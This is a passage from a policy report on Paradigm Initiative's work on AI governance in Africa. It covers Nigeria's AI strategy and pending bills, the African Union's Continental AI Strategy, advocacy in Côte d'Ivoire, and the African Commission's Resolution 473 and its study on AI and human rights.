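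Outside assessments are mixed. Okeke wrote in Techsoma in July 2025 that the Nigeria AI Collective was managing the strategy, but that detailed timelines and funding mechanisms were still missing. Balogun reported in BusinessDay that the *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* rated Nigeria's implementation as impressive but found it short of committed financing. The government has since unveiled a $7.5m fund and opened a hub to speed up the use of AI in public institutions, as Oluokun reported in June 2026 in *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation*.

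Safeguards have moved more slowly than adoption. NITDA's own AI roadmap, from March 2025, sets 18-month targets of halving document processing times and having 80% of staff use AI tools. According to Buza and Taha, the AI Ethics Expert Group was still only a plan in July 2026, almost two years after the ministry proposed it. They also report that the National Human Rights Commission has set up a unit to deal with technology companies over harms from AI, a step PIN could welcome.

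The strategy's formal status is also a little unclear. Emenike (2026), in *Tijani: FG Pushes Local Language AI Model, Expands Fibre Infrastructure*, reported in March that it was ready for rollout and that the ministry expected the National Assembly to give final approval within weeks. A strategy does not normally need the legislature's approval. Buza and Taha treat the NAIS as published and non-binding, and do not mention such a step.

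### The AI Trust and the bills

The government announced on 4 February 2025 that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved a National AI Trust. Buza and Taha describe it as an established body of ten AI experts and ministers. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* instead lists it as "under deliberation" since 12 June 2026, when Tijani presented the vision for it at a meeting in London. It is hard to count the Trust as a working safeguard when the minister was still presenting the vision for it sixteen months after the announcement.

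Nigeria had no dedicated AI law in July 2026, but several bills were pending. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, from an association of privacy professionals, traces the first of them to 2021 and reports that the House combined the earlier bills in December 2024 for a second reading. Buza and Taha list three main proposals:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
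| National AI Regulatory Authority Bill (HB 1810) | October 2024, House | Create a central authority to oversee and enforce AI policies; combines four proposals |
| National AI Commission Bill (SB 731) | February 2025, Senate | Create a standalone regulator for AI |
| Nigerian AI Bill (HB 2567) | October 2025, House | Set rules for the ethical development, deployment and governance of AI |

Two of these bills would each create a new regulator, and the strategy also proposes one. If all of them went ahead, a person harmed by an AI system might not know where to complain. This is a good reason to consolidate the bills, as participants agreed at the legislators' retreat that PIN co-hosted in November 2025. PIN's page on its AI work does not mention the Trust or any of the three bills. Buza and Taha note that the full texts of the bills are not public, which makes it hard for anyone outside the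 National Assembly to check them for human rights safeguards.

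## Its part in the African Union strategy and the African Commission's study

PIN became involved with the African Union's strategy late, signing an open letter three days after the Executive Council had adopted the text. It has since used the strategy mainly to lobby national governments. Its connection with the African Commission began earlier. Both of its early papers on Nigeria cite the Commission's Resolution 473.

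### What the Continental AI Strategy contains

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is largely a plan for economic and social development. It has five focus areas:

- using AI to benefit African people, institutions and businesses;
- addressing the risks of AI;
- building up energy supply, broadband, computing power, data and skills;
- cooperating within Africa and with other regions;
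- attracting public and private investment.

A later chapter adds a sixth, governance and regulation, which the summary includes under risk.

Under the African Union strategy's guiding principles, anyone who develops or uses AI in Africa should respect all the human rights in the African Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Nigeria's draft strategy, which came out a month later, did not cite any human rights treaty.

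Several of the proposed actions resemble what PIN had asked of Nigeria. The African Union wants standards for the public procurement of AI, and independent national institutions to oversee its use and give people access to a remedy. It also recommends public registers of the AI systems in use in each country. A register would list the people a system may affect, any incidents and how to complain. If a city used software to decide who receives a cash benefit, a rejected applicant could learn from the register that software had played a part and find out where to object.

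The African Union strategy recommends impact assessments before and after a system's launch, but mainly for harm to women and vulnerable groups, while Effoduh wanted a full human rights assessment of every system. The strategy also lists policing among the public services that AI could improve. Its chapter on safety warns of "illegal surveillance", a phrase that excludes surveillance a government has made legal.

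The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, the African Union and its members are supposed to set up governance bodies, write national strategies, raise money and train officials. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028, so it is too early to judge the strategy by its results.

Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy through their own national strategies. The African Union promises to adapt its help to each country's electricity supply, skills and data laws. It also plans an index of each country's readiness for AI, which might embarrass a slow government but could not force it to act.

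Paradigm Initiative (PIN) does not appear in the strategy's acknowledgements. They name officials from the African Union and regional economic blocs, staff of UNESCO (which gave technical support), and a few individual experts. They also name someone from the African Commission, so the human rights body could contribute directly to the drafting. PIN's AI page lists several submissions to UN processes, but none on the African Union's draft.

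Paradigm Initiative's *Locked Out of the AI Revolution* (2023), which came out before the strategy, describes Africa as historically a passive recipient of technologies and of the international rules that govern them. The African Union likewise wants African states to take a larger part in global talks on AI. But the African Commission had made the same point in 2021, so the similarity is not good evidence that Paradigm Initiative influenced the strategy.

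### The open letter of July 2024

The *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government* (MISA, 2024), dated 22 July, came from a coalition convened by Pollicy, a Ugandan civic technology group, and the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA). It has about 40 signatories, including PIN, Mozilla and members of a union of African content moderators. The heads of Pollicy and MISA produced it with a technology policy researcher, and PIN is not listed among the people who produced it.

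The coalition made three requests:

1. Heads of state should attend the next African Union Assembly, and discuss and adopt both the strategy and the African Digital Compact, a companion text on digital development.
2. The chairperson of the African Union Commission should stress how important it is for member states to implement the Data Policy Framework, the African Union's existing guidance on governing data.
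3. The African Union Commission and its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, should build better partnerships with civil society and African communities.

None of these requests would have changed the strategy's wording. The signatories praised it and did not ask for impact assessments, limits on policing or a right to a remedy. Most usefully, they warned that national implementation was "currently only a recommendation", so the strategy's success would depend on governments turning it into binding policies of their own.

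The coalition's letter responded to the communications ministers, who had endorsed the strategy at a meeting on 11–13 June. By the time the letter came out, the Executive Council had adopted the strategy at the session that ended on 19 July, but the letter does not mention this. The organisers may have written the text earlier and spent the intervening weeks collecting signatures.

The delay did not matter much for the second and third requests, which were about implementation. The first was still possible, since the Assembly of heads of state ranks above the Council, but the published strategy mentions only the Council's adoption. The coalition also had at least one link to the drafting through Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who signed as a consulting expert on the strategy.

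### Using the strategy in Côte d'Ivoire

Nine months later, PIN made its clearest attempt to use the strategy at national level. On 16 April 2025 it brought together more than 30 people in Abidjan, including policymakers, technologists, human rights defenders, women's rights groups and organisations of people with disabilities, to discuss Côte d'Ivoire's new National AI and Data Governance Strategy and its cybercrime law. Suleiman and Sene (2025) turned the discussion into a policy brief for PIN, *Advancing Rights-Based AI Strategy in Côte d'Ivoire*, and added comparisons with Kenya and Brazil.

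Suleiman and Sene welcome the government's ambition but find five gaps in its strategy. They then make six recommendations, which do not match the gaps one to one:

| Gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| No detailed ethical and human rights framework | A human rights addendum to the strategy |
| Outdated laws and no dedicated oversight bodies | A Digital Rights Act in 2025 and a permanent task force |
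| Too little attention to equity, gender and vulnerable groups | None specifically, though affected communities would help write the addendum |
| No implementation milestones | A public tracker with updates every six months |
| A narrow definition of human rights risks | None specifically, though the addendum could widen it |

The two remaining recommendations are that civil society should work with the government on a framework that respects rights and should raise awareness of the harms AI can cause.

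The addendum would be a separate document setting out how to protect human rights at each stage of an AI system's life. The request was practical because the government had just launched its strategy and was unlikely to rewrite it. Suleiman and Sene also want public bodies and companies to assess the risks before an AI product reaches the market or a public service. Effoduh had also set the condition that the assessment come first, which El-Usman's 2022 paper had left unclear.

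The tracker would set performance indicators for the strategy so that the public could hold the government to its plans. For example, if officials promised to train 500 teachers by June and had trained 50, anyone could see the shortfall. Suleiman and Sene argue that without such benchmarks, it becomes almost impossible to tell whether the government is carrying out the strategy as intended.

The case for new legislation in Côte d'Ivoire is strong, but the deadline is unrealistic. The country's data protection law dates from 2013, and Suleiman and Sene count it among eight in Africa that do not appear to regulate automated processing at all. Their brief, dated April 2025, left the government about eight months to pass a Digital Rights Act. Nigeria's digital rights bill was still a draft in November 2025.

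Suleiman and Sene make surprisingly little use of the African Union's strategy. In their executive summary, they urge the government to integrate it, but they do not say which parts, and for the addendum they point to UNESCO and the OECD instead. They could have cited the strategy's registers of AI systems or its independent bodies for redress. An Ivorian official might have found those easier to defend because African governments had already endorsed them.

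In 2025 PIN counted about 16 African countries with a national AI strategy, whereas the African Union had counted six in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The two counts may not be comparable. The African Union included only stand-alone AI strategies, which left out Kenya, South Africa and Uganda because they were dealing with AI alongside other technologies. PIN does not say what it counted as a strategy, or whether all 16 countries were among the 27 it assessed for Londa.

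### What Resolution 473 asks for

The African Commission, often abbreviated to ACHPR, adopted Resolution 473 more than three years before the African Union had a strategy. The ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021) has seven numbered paragraphs, five of them addressed to states. The Commission calls on states to:

- make sure that AI is compatible with the African Charter and other human rights instruments;
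- adapt imported AI to African conditions and needs;
- be transparent about their use of AI, and make sure that the people affected can easily understand its decisions;
- work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework;
- keep technologies with far-reaching consequences under meaningful human control.

The Commission also asks the African Union and regional bodies to work towards a regional regulatory framework. The Continental AI Strategy only partly meets this request, because it recommends regulation but does not impose any.

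The Commission links the demand about imported technology to "global epistemic injustice", which roughly means that the world unfairly neglects what some people know and have experienced. For example, a bank in Lagos might buy credit-scoring software designed for customers with salaries and credit cards. The software may give an inaccurate score to a market trader who is paid in cash and saves through an informal group. Adjusting it to local conditions could help the trader get a loan.

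But adapting a system does not necessarily make it safer for human rights. If a supplier retrained facial recognition software to identify Nigerian faces more accurately, the police would make fewer mistakes but could also follow protesters more easily. The demand for local adaptation therefore protects rights only if the first demand, that AI be compatible with the Charter, is also met.

In PIN's 2021 brief, Effoduh wanted Nigeria to align its policy with the resolution, while in the 2022 paper El-Usman listed it as soft law guidance. The resolution also supports a warning in Effoduh's brief that El-Usman dropped. In the preamble, the Commission notes that AI in criminal justice, law enforcement, immigration and border control has implications for the rights to liberty, privacy and equality, and Effoduh warned about nearly the same uses nine months later.

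However, the resolution still offered little guidance when El-Usman cited it in October 2022. In a single paragraph, the Commission had listed principles that Nigeria could use, including privacy, fairness and accountability, but it had not yet worked out the guide to applying them that El-Usman wanted. In the last paragraph, it committed itself to a study "to further develop guidelines and norms", together with an African group of experts.

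### The Commission's study and PIN's contribution

Two members of the Commission, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, led the study. The Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria gave technical support and organised an inception meeting and the expert meetings.

The draft went through two rounds of review in 2024, both described in the Commission's announcement, which Future Media News carried in *African Commission on Human and People's Rights (ACHPR) Focal Point* (2024). Experts examined the first version in Nairobi on 2–4 May. The Commission then invited technology experts, human rights practitioners, and national and international representatives to review a revised version in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October. After further changes, it opened the draft of more than 140 pages to public comment in April 2025 and allowed only a month for responses, until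 8 May.

The ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) examines the rights in the African Charter one at a time, from dignity and fair trial to work, health and education. It has separate chapters on the rights of groups, such as children and people with disabilities, and on peoples' rights, which belong to whole communities and include the rights to development and self-determination. The Commission can use peoples' rights to treat dependence on foreign technology as a human rights problem as well as an economic one.

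The Commission sees benefits in AI, such as more accurate voter registration, better harvests and medical diagnosis in remote areas. It weighs these against the risks of mass surveillance, biased policing and courts, and job losses among low-skilled workers. It warns of "data colonialism", in which powerful technology companies, mostly from outside Africa, exploit Africans' data, often without proper consent. It also cautions that many Africans have basic needs that AI cannot meet.

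MISA's *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025) summarises the draft and adds two less familiar concerns, that data centres use a lot of energy and contribute to carbon emissions, and that relying too heavily on AI in schools could displace the ways older people pass on knowledge. MISA concludes that Africa needs fairness audits, transparency requirements and ways to obtain redress. Bola-Saliu had asked for fairness audits in her review of Nigeria's draft, but many other groups ask for them too.

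Paradigm Initiative writes that in 2024 it contributed to the review of the draft study "as part of a regional group of experts". The Nairobi meeting seems the more likely occasion, because it was for experts and the Kigali meeting was for a broader audience. The Commission's announcement and the Pretoria centre's notice confirm that there was a review that year, but neither names the outside participants, so they don't confirm that PIN took part. PIN does not describe its comments or identify any passage that changed because of them.

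During the 2025 public consultation, ICNL made a joint submission with CIPESA, the Women of Uganda Network, the Baseiota Foundation and Thomas & Michael Advocates/Walezi Wa Katiba, all members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa. PIN is not named among the contributors, and nothing in the submission suggests it was involved, although it had signed the same open letter as the Women of Uganda Network the year before.

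It is unclear whether the Commission has finished the study. The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 85th Ordinary Session* (2025), from October, does not list it among the documents the Commission adopted or examined. The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 39th Extraordinary Session* (2025), from December, does not list it either.

The next three communiqués do not mention the study either, although the Commission was working on related subjects. In March 2026 it reviewed guidelines on access to data, according to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026). The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) records that the Commission adopted a study on climate change and human rights in the spring. In July it reviewed draft guidelines on the responsibilities of technology companies in Africa, according to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 88th Ordinary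 Session* (2026).

The Commission may have adopted the AI study in mid-2025, before the first of these sessions, or at its most recent session, which ended in Dakar on 21 October 2026 (APAnews, *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar*, 2026). If it has not, lawyers who want to cite the Commission's detailed reading of the Charter on AI still have only a draft.
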